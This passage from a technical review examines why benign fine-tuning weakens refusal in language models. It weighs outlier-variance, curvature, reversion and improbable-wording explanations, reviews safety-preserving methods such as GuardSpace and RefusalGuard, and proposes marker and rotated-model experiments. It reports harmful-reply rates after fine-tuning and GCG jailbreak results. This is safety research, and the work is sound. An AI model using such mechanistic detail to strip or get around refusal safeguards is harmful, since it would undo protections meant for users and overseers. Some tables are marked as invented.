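If g is perpendicular to the sharp directions, the first term does no harm. But Hg may still have a component along them, in which case the displacement in those directions grows with t². The harm grows with the square of the displacement, and so with t⁴, which means that doubling the training time makes it 16 times as large. The harm is at least about γ²t⁴/8, where γ is the size of the component of Hg along the sharp directions, weighted by their sharpness.

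This law assumes that the starting model is optimal for refusal, that nearly all of the sensitivity lies in a few directions, that the first gradient has almost no component along those directions, and that γ is not zero. The derivation also uses plain gradient descent in very small steps and covers only the beginning of training. If the first gradient already points partly along a sharp direction, the harm grows with t² instead. The degradation that Springer and colleagues call inevitable is inevitable only under these conditions.

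Their main experiments test parts of the argument other than the fourth power. They found a few large eigenvalues in F, as the theory requires. In two small models, they also scored how strongly the updates from training on each of seven datasets overlapped with the sharp directions. With full fine-tuning, datasets that made the model more harmful generally scored higher, except for one selected set of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness.

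Guo and colleagues found that after benign fine-tuning, the largest curvature eigenvalue for refusal rose 11.2-fold in the last MLP layer's output matrix, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. But they estimated curvature from the gradients of the refusal text, which are small while the model assigns that text high probability and grow once it stops refusing. The rise in curvature may therefore be partly a result of lost refusal rather than its cause.

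The curvature and outlier accounts overlap for matrices that read from the stream. The sensitivity of refusal to a weight change D in such a matrix is the average over prompts of (Σₜ δₜᵀDaₜ)², where δₜ is now the effect of the matrix's output on the probability of refusing. Large activations and large δₜ both raise this sensitivity. If two directions have equal activation variance but different δₜ, the curvature account predicts that a change along the direction with larger δₜ does more harm, while the outlier account, which considers only variance, predicts no difference.

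The two explanations also predict different timing. If high-variance directions explain the damage, it should begin with the first steps and slow down once the model has learned those directions. The fourth-power law implies a slow start and then an acceleration. In the runs Cao and colleagues tracked that ended with weakened refusal, the separation at the template token had fallen to 50% after 25 of 200 steps, close to its final 45%. By then, the rate of harmful answers had risen by 9 percentage points, out of an eventual 22. This looks more like a fast start, though the period the law describes could have ended before step 25.

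### A pull back towards earlier training

Another account holds that fine-tuning tends to undo whatever a model learned last. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes an influential version by Ji and colleagues (2024), who compare a model to a spring. In their comparison, each training dataset pulls the model towards its distribution with a force proportional to the dataset's size. There is far more pretraining data than safety data, so when later training disturbs the model, it moves back towards its pretrained behaviour.

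Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, looked for this pull in a model's activations. They used the model's training history to define a reversion direction, which points back towards the behaviour that the large early phase of training produced. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and measured the cosine similarity between the drift in its activations and that direction. The similarity was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20, when this direction accounted for about 42% of the squared size of the drift. Every measurement exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions.

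Poppi and Lukas also tested whether the direction matters. When they blocked movement along it, the share of harmful replies was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, and the model learned its new task almost as well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but some harmful replies remained, and they do not claim to have found the only safety direction.

Under the reversion account, how easily fine-tuning erases a behaviour depends more on when the model learned it than on which directions it occupies. To test this against the outlier account, a researcher could teach a model two new behaviours in the same late phase of training, one that relies on high-variance directions and one that doesn't. Later fine-tuning should remove the first behaviour sooner if the outlier account is right, whereas both should fade at about the same rate if the reversion account is right.

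The accounts would be hard to tell apart if the reversion direction were itself a high-variance direction, which it could be, since outlier coordinates also form early in training. Reversion alone also does not easily explain why the effect depends on the fine-tuning data. If any fine-tuning caused reversion, training on mathematics problems should have weakened refusal in more than one of Cao and colleagues' models.

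### Refusals as improbable outputs

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that later fine-tuning erases refusals easily because of how they are worded. By "outlier" they mean a kind of reply that the original model would rarely produce, which is unrelated to outlier dimensions. Chat models answer ordinary instructions in many ways, but half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock phrase like this has little connection to the request or to the rest of the model's language, so a model both learns and loses it quickly.

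To test this, they measured the gradient that different target replies produce in the model's output layer, using the same four harmful prompts.

| Target reply | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 58.6 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 54.4 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 26.2 |
| Natural reply specific to the prompt | 7.3 |

A fixed refusal thus behaved much like an arbitrary sentence that the model had to memorise. The natural replies were also longer and more varied, so the measurement doesn't isolate the effect of improbability.

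Zhang and colleagues next safety-trained three base models on either fixed refusals or natural explanations of why a request is harmful, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 benign examples. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after the benign fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
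| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

In every case, models trained on natural explanations were safer than those trained on fixed refusals, both before and after the later fine-tuning. Their increase in harmful replies was clearly smaller only in Llama (26 points against 38). In Mistral the increases were similar, and in Qwen the increase was slightly larger with natural explanations. The results are better evidence that natural explanations improve safety training than that they make it last longer.

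The link between improbability and later harm is also modest. Zhang and colleagues measured how improbable each trained model's safety replies were under the original model. Within a single model and dataset, this measure had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.67 with the later increase in harm. Across all their settings, the correlation was only 0.28.

Huang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by deriving a rebound force that opposes a model's current behaviour during fine-tuning and grows as its replies become less varied. In the simplest case, the force on an aligned model is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible next tokens when it refuses. For the first token, this sum is 1 if every refusal starts the same way, but only 0.05 (20 × 0.05²) if 20 first tokens are equally likely. The derivation assumes that the way examples influence one another stays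 fairly stable during training. Their experiments with more and less varied safety data were consistent with the theory.

This account predicts that two models with the same outlier dimensions will differ in how long they keep refusing during later fine-tuning if one learned to refuse with a fixed sentence and the other with varied replies. The outlier account predicts a difference only if the wording also changes how far refusal overlaps with high-variance directions, which it might. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that when refusals begin with the same few tokens, safety training changes the activations along only a few directions, and that these approximate the directions that control refusal. Repetitive wording could then be why refusal depends on so few directions. A test of the outlier account should therefore use the same refusal wording for all the models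 it compares.

### A fragility score without outlier variance

*Skin-Deep*, whose fragility score needs no fine-tuning, comes closest to the practical aim of the outlier hypothesis. But the score has no term for outlier variance, and the method avoids most outliers.

At each layer, the method looks for a direction v that maximises

vᵀ(Σ_chat − 100Σ_base)v

where the two covariance matrices come from the chat model and its base model on the same prompts. An outlier direction with a variance of 1,000 in both models would score −99,000. A direction with a variance of 1 in the chat model and 0.001 in the base model would score 0.9. The search therefore favours directions that the base model hardly uses.

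The fragility score then adds up the layers:

Σ (ℓ/L) |d| (1 − c)

Here ℓ is the layer and L is the number of layers. The quantity d is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along v, divided by their spread, so a large variance alone does not raise the score. The last factor contains c, the absolute cosine similarity between v and the refusal direction. A model scores as more fragile if harmful and harmless prompts separate strongly in late layers along directions other than the refusal direction.

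The evidence that this score predicts fragility is thin. Five of the models in the LoRA experiments answered almost no harmful requests at first. After training on 200 harmless examples, four of them answered every harmful test request, while Gemma-2-9B answered 68% on average. Gemma also had the lowest score of the five, but a score with no predictive value would have a one-in-five chance of being lowest for that model. Gemma's advantage was also not stable, since it answered every harmful request after training on 10 to 150 examples. The rates are far higher than in Guo and colleagues' LoRA runs with 100 Alpaca examples, which suggests that the training recipe or how responses were scored greatly affects the results.

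The paper also measured the effect of removing a high-variance direction, the first principal direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut refusals from 14% to 2%, while removing the refusal direction had no effect. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the first principal direction left refusals almost unchanged (86% to 84%), while removing the refusal direction cut them to 68%. A high-variance direction can therefore matter for refusal in one model and hardly at all in another. However, Llama refused so rarely in this test that its result depends on a dozen prompts.

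Gemma does not fit the outlier hypothesis well. Its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the first principal direction, compared with about 0.3 between the refusal direction and the closest principal direction in each of the other three models. If high-variance directions were the most easily disrupted by fine-tuning, Gemma should have lost refusal first, yet it was the only one of the four that still refused some harmful requests after fine-tuning on 200 examples. But half of the prompts used to find the principal directions were harmful, which adds variance along the refusal direction and may exaggerate the overlap.

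## Interventions that could test the hypothesis directly

A direct test of the hypothesis has to control which activation directions an update can use, then check whether the model still refuses. Several methods for protecting refusal during fine-tuning already provide this control, but their developers built them to keep models safe, and the comparisons they ran don't settle what role outliers play.

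### Blocking changes on harmful prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, describe GuardSpace, a method that trains LoRA adapters to have almost no effect when the model reads a harmful prompt. They run 520 such prompts through the original model and collect the activations that enter each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix X. They then compute C = XXᵀ, a covariance matrix without the average subtracted. If a direction has an eigenvalue of zero in C, none of these activations has any component along it. The projector P keeps only such directions, and the layer becomes

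W′ + BAP

where W′ is the original matrix minus the adapter's starting value. Since PX = 0, the adapter changes nothing on these prompts, whatever values B and A take during training. GuardSpace also starts the adapter in the parts of the original matrix that contribute least on harmful prompts.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, mostly grade-school mathematics problems. Before fine-tuning, 2.4% of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful, and it solved 13.8% of the problems.

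| Harmful examples in the data | Harmful replies, LoRA | Harmful replies, GuardSpace | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 2.8% | 24.6% | 26.0% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 3.6% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 2.4% | 24.6% | 24.4% |

The projector accounts for nearly all of the reduction in harmful replies. With 10% harmful examples, removing it raised harmful replies from 3.6% to 52.0%, while removing the special starting point raised them only to 5.2%. The projector also needs enough prompts. With 120 prompts, 24.8% of replies were harmful, but with more than about 220 the rate settled at 4–6%.

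GuardSpace probably blocks updates along outlier dimensions. If 520 prompts have ten tokens each, they supply 5,200 activations, more than the 4,096 coordinates of this model's residual stream. Usually no direction would then have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so in practice the method has to treat very small eigenvalues as zero. It would therefore block updates along the directions with the most energy on harmful prompts, including any outlier dimensions that are large on those prompts.

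The outlier hypothesis predicts that refusal should survive if a projector blocks updates through the directions harmful prompts use, but almost every other account predicts the same. Suppose harmful prompts use an outlier coordinate and a separate refusal coordinate, while the new task needs a third. The projector blocks updates through the first two and allows them through the third. If refusal survives, blocking either coordinate could be the reason. To find out which, a researcher would have to block each one alone and compare the results with blocking an equal number of random directions.

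Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, use null spaces differently. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last transformer layer to block gradients from harmful examples before they reach the earlier layers. In six combinations of model and dataset, the attack success rate after fine-tuning stayed close to its original level. But the layer blocks harmful examples from changing the earlier layers along any direction, so its success is no evidence about outliers. It also isn't meant to block gradients from benign examples, which can weaken refusal too.

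### Penalising movement in the refusal subspace

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect a few refusal directions instead of everything that harmful prompts use. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small modules that edit its activations. If the columns of U are the refusal directions of the original model, and a module changes an activation from h to h̃, the training loss includes a penalty proportional to

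‖UUᵀ(h̃ − h)‖²

This is the squared size of the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace. Edits in other directions cost nothing.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 70.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when the training used LoRA, and with 0.9% when it used RefusalGuard. After benign training on mathematics problems, the compliance rates were 36.0% for LoRA and 3.5% for RefusalGuard, and accuracy on the new task was 81.0% and 79.3% respectively. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RefusalGuard's penalty, because RefusalGuard also edits activations, whereas LoRA changes weights. Asif and Amiri isolated that effect by varying the penalty's strength while keeping everything else the same.

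| Penalty weight | Attack success rate | Drift of the refusal subspace | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.31 | 0.781 |
| 0.05 | 17% | 0.15 | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 0.11 | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.05 | 0.749 |

Drift is 0 if the refusal subspace computed after training matches the original, and 1 if the two are perpendicular. The steady fall in attacks is good evidence that movement inside the refusal subspace contributes to the loss of refusal. The evidence would be stronger with a control that penalised movement in the same number of random directions, since any penalty might make training change the model less.

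Asif and Amiri did not measure activation variance, but they report a related quantity, the cosine similarity between an activation on a harmful prompt and its projection onto the refusal subspace. This equals the length of the projection divided by the length of the activation, so its square is the share of the activation's energy in the subspace. The similarity was 0.91 before fine-tuning, so about 83% of the energy lay in what appear to be just four directions. Four random directions would hold about 0.1%.

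Taken at face value, this strongly supports the third premise, since refusal would lie in some of the model's highest-energy directions, but Asif and Amiri did not subtract the average activation. If harmful and harmless prompts share a large average that overlaps with the refusal subspace, the energy could be high while the variance is low. The figure is also hard to reconcile with *Skin-Deep*, which found only moderate similarity between refusal and the closest principal direction in most models. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average would be an easy way to resolve this.

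They also measured the component of the training gradient, taken with respect to the activations, that lies in the refusal subspace. It grew from 12% to 46% of the gradient's length over 1,000 steps of training without the penalty. Because this measure uses only the gradient, it doesn't depend on how much activations vary along the refusal directions. Training can evidently push against refusal for reasons unrelated to variance.

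### Starting adapters in high-variance directions

An older method, EVA, takes almost the opposite approach to GuardSpace (Paischer, Alkin and Deisenroth, 2024, *Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning via Explained Variance Adaptation*). It initialises the rows of LoRA's matrix A with the leading principal directions, along which activations on the new task's data vary most, instead of with random vectors.

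This makes the first gradients larger. The gradient for B is δ(Aa)ᵀ, where a is the activation and δ is the upstream gradient. If the size of δ is unrelated to a, the average squared size of this gradient is proportional to

tr(AΣAᵀ)

where Σ is the activation covariance. When the rows of A are perpendicular unit vectors, this is the sum of the variances along them. Two rows along directions with variances of 100 and 50 give 150, while two rows along directions with a variance of 1 give 2. Paischer and colleagues found that training did converge faster, and that EVA had the highest average score on eight common-sense reasoning tasks across five models. Their experiments cover language, images and decision-making, and compare learning speed and accuracy rather than refusal.

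A first test would be to compare refusal after fine-tuning with EVA and with randomly initialised adapters, at equal update size. If the hypothesis is right, EVA should damage refusal more. However, the adapter's A matrix keeps training, so its starting directions don't limit where the update ends up. In the GuardSpace experiments without the projector, adapters that started in the weight components least relevant to harmful prompts still produced 52.0% harmful replies, nearly as many as ordinary LoRA.

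A better version would freeze A, with its rows set to high-variance, random or low-variance directions, and train only B. *Direction or Magnitude?* already compared high-variance and random directions for task learning, and a refusal test would need few changes. But if refusal fell more with high-variance adapters, the reason might be that refusal lies in those directions, or that these adapters change the model more in every respect. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to determine where a behaviour lies before fine-tuning begins.

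### A proposed experiment with marker behaviours

The proposed experiment would train one model on several harmless behaviours, some that depend on high-variance directions and some that depend on low-variance ones, then fine-tune it further and measure which behaviours are removed.

1. Take a small open chat model and the data for the later fine-tuning. At a middle layer, measure how much the normalised activations vary along each direction on that data, leaving out the first token. Choose ten high-variance directions, preferably ones that nearly coincide with outlier coordinates, and ten low-variance ones.

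2. Teach the model one marker behaviour per direction. For example, whenever a request mentions a lighthouse, the reply ends with the word "cobalt". During this training, make the earlier layers add a signal along the chosen direction when the lighthouse appears, and make the later layers produce "cobalt" when the signal is present. In repeat runs, swap the markers between high-variance and low-variance directions, in case some words are easier to remember.

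3. Check that each marker depends on its direction. Removing the signal should stop the marker, and adding it by hand should produce the marker without a lighthouse. If a marker survives the removal, the model has stored it somewhere else.

4. Fine-tune the model on unrelated data, such as mathematics problems, that contain no lighthouses and no markers. At regular intervals, count how often each marker still appears when it should.

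All the markers are in the same model, so the same weight update acts on all of them. This removes the differences in safety training and model family that weaken most existing comparisons.

The markers also have to start out equally strong. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 along a high-variance direction and 0.2 along a low-variance one. The trigger adds a signal of size s, which later layers multiply by a weight w, raising the marker's score by ws. With s = 12 and w = 0.5, both markers' scores rise by 6. In activation units, the midpoint between no signal and a full signal is s/2 = 6 from either end. That is three standard deviations even in the noisier direction, so both markers work almost every time. The markers then differ in how much the fine-tuning data varies along their directions.

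If the two signals were the same size in standard deviations, the high-variance marker would be easier to erase even when fine-tuning changed both weights equally. The low-variance signal would be 1.2 and would need a weight of 5 to have the same effect. If fine-tuning lowered both weights by 0.25, the high-variance marker would lose 3 of its 6 points and the low-variance marker only 0.3. This version is still worth running, because natural features in high-variance directions may well have larger signals. But a difference between the markers could come from the size of the signals or from where the updates went.

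The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how often markers might still appear after fine-tuning, and what each pattern would suggest.

| High-variance markers | Low-variance markers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | Supports the outlier hypothesis |
| 75% | 75% | Variance makes no difference; fits the reversion account |
| 90% | 60% | Contradicts the outlier hypothesis |

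The curvature account also gives little reason to expect a difference, because matched markers should be about equally sensitive to a given weight change.

If a marker disappears, two further checks can locate the damage: whether the trigger still produces a signal along the chosen direction, and whether adding that signal by hand still produces the marker. If the signal is present but no longer has any effect, fine-tuning has changed how later layers read the direction, as the hypothesis predicts. If the signal is missing but adding it by hand still produces the marker, the damage is in earlier layers, and high variance along that direction doesn't explain it.

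Researchers should also test how easily a lost marker can be restored, because a weak signal can still be useful. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on medical data. It still refused plain harmful requests but was vulnerable to GCG, an automated search for jailbreak text. In one layer, they edited the matrices that write to the residual stream to amplify their existing output along the original model's refusal direction. This reduced GCG's success rate from 31% to 4%, while amplifying the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction in the same layer reduced it only to 25%. This kind of edit can only strengthen a signal that is still present, so the medical training had not erased it.

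A positive result would show that fine-tuning can remove behaviours sooner when they lie in high-variance directions. Showing that refusal lies in those directions would also require measuring how much it overlaps with them in the same model.

### Separating coordinates from variance

If the high-variance markers do fade first, the cause could be the variance itself or the fact that the variance sits in single coordinates. Rotating the residual stream separates these. Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RᵀR = I. The rotated model, or twin, replaces every activation x in the stream with Rx, every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ, and every matrix M that writes to it with RM. A reading matrix then computes

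(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

which is what it computed before. The token embeddings rotate in the same way. RMSNorm needs one adjustment, because it multiplies each coordinate by its own gain. The researcher first merges these gains into the matrices that follow and keeps them fixed at 1.

The rotated twin gives the same replies as the original, including the markers. Rotation changes the covariance matrix from Σ to RΣRᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the high-variance directions have as much variance as before. But a random rotation spreads each of these directions over many coordinates, which removes the outlier coordinates. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) calculate in *From Attention to Activation* that when one coordinate dominates a vector, the vector's kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so in a large model the rotation could lower the kurtosis from the thousands to about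 3.

Plain gradient descent treats the original and the twin alike. If the gradient for W is G = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ, the twin's activations are Raₜ and its gradient is

Σₜ δₜ(Raₜ)ᵀ = GRᵀ

One step with learning rate η therefore gives

WRᵀ − ηGRᵀ = (W − ηG)Rᵀ

This is a rotated version of the original model's updated matrix. The same argument applies to the matrices that write to the stream. After one step the two models still compute the same function, so their next gradients also match, and this continues at every step of the run. Apart from rounding errors, every marker must survive equally well in both models.

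This argument fails for Adam because Adam scales each weight's gradient separately, and this scaling doesn't commute with a rotation. In the earlier two-input example, the sign step moved equally along the high-variance and low-variance directions in the original model, where each direction was a single coordinate. In the twin, where the directions were diagonal, the whole step lay along the high-variance direction. The two models therefore compute different functions from the first step on.

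*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* tests this prediction on small transformers, with rotations inside the attention heads instead of the residual stream. It compares an original model with a rotated copy and with a "noise twin", whose weights differ from the original's by tiny random amounts. After one Adam step, the rotated copy's outputs differed from the original's about 10,000 times as much as the noise twin's did. By the end of training, the products of the query and key matrices in the rotated copy and the original were 56% apart. With gradient descent, the rotated copy stayed as close to the original as the noise twin did. The marker experiment should also include a noise twin, since small differences can grow during training.

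Gradient descent and Adam also differ in speed, so a direct comparison between them is hard to interpret. The same paper uses an intermediate optimiser, scalar-Adam, which adapts its step size but applies the same scale to all the weights. Like gradient descent, it treats rotated copies alike. If the markers behave differently under Adam and scalar-Adam, Adam's scaling of individual weights is the likely reason.

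The next table adds these controls to the experiment, again with invented numbers. Each cell gives the retention of high-variance markers, then that of low-variance markers.

| Run | If variance matters | If outlier coordinates matter | If neither matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, original | 60% / 90% | 60% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
| Adam, rotated twin | 40% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
| Gradient descent, original | 30% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 75% / 75% |
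| Gradient descent, rotated twin | 30% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 75% / 75% |

Unlike the first row, the second row can distinguish the first two explanations. If outlier coordinates cause the fragility, removing them by rotation should protect the high-variance markers. If variance causes it, the rotation should not help and may do harm, because Adam no longer spreads its steps as evenly between high-variance and low-variance directions. The last two rows must agree whichever explanation is right, so comparing them also checks the code.

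The comparison should use checkpoints with the same total weight change and report how well each model has learned the new task, because rotations can make Adam less effective. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse after a rotation that mixed all its weights. But when Zhang, Maes and colleagues used a rotation that mixed only weights belonging to the same output neuron, GPT-2 trained slightly better than it did without rotation. Rotating the residual stream mixes each neuron's input weights in a similar way, so it may do little harm.

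A short fine-tuning run may not separate the twins enough to measure. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis*, rotated copies of the public GPT-2 model could still be merged after fine-tuning by averaging their weights, with no loss in performance, but copies trained separately from the start could not. The run should therefore continue until at least some markers have clearly weakened.

### Models trained without outliers

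Another control is a model that never developed outliers. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, the 1.4-billion-parameter one mentioned earlier. They replaced Adam with Muon, gave RMSNorm a single gain instead of one per coordinate, and added a trainable matrix after the token embeddings to spread out large values. Excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 in standard models, and the changes slowed training by only 2%. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), switching to Muon alone did not reduce the outliers enough.

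A researcher could give this outlier-free model and an ordinary one the same safety training, fine-tune both on the same benign data and compare how much refusal behaviour each loses. If the outlier-free model keeps much more of its refusal behaviour, outliers would be a plausible cause. But the models differ in three design choices, any of which could affect refusal. The Muon optimiser, for example, might matter more through its other effects on pretraining than through preventing outliers.

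Kurtosis near zero also doesn't mean that variance is evenly spread, since the rotated twin would have near-zero kurtosis too. The first step should therefore be to measure the variance along each principal direction of Park and colleagues' model. If a few directions still carry most of the variance, the marker experiment can be run on that model as in the rotated twin. If the variance is evenly spread, the model has no high-variance directions in which to place a marker, and only the overall comparison of refusal is possible.

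Kaul and colleagues' optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients, applies Adam's scaling and rotates the result back. In their smaller tests, models trained with Adam had an activation kurtosis of 140, compared with about 3 for models trained with plain gradient descent. OrthoAdam combined with a change to the attention softmax also brought kurtosis down to about 3, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The softmax change alone removed attention sinks but not the outliers, so comparing two models that differ only in the use of OrthoAdam would isolate the effect of the outliers better than Park and colleagues' recipe does.

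OrthoAdam could also replace the rotated twin, because running Adam on gradients rotated by R is equivalent to running it on a model rotated by R. A researcher could fine-tune the original model once with Adam and once with OrthoAdam, then compare the markers directly.

Changes to the architecture can suppress outliers too. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes a model whose kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style model over 420 billion tokens. Several outlier-free models with different designs would make a stronger control than a single model, because they are less likely to share some other property that protects refusal.

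Comparisons between separately trained models also need several random seeds and the same weight decay. McClendon and colleagues continued training one small model from near the point where its activations were largest. Its typical activation size fell by 11% with weight decay, even at a constant learning rate, but kept growing without it. If two models were trained with different weight decay, a difference in how long they keep refusing could therefore come from the overall size of their activations rather than from their outliers.
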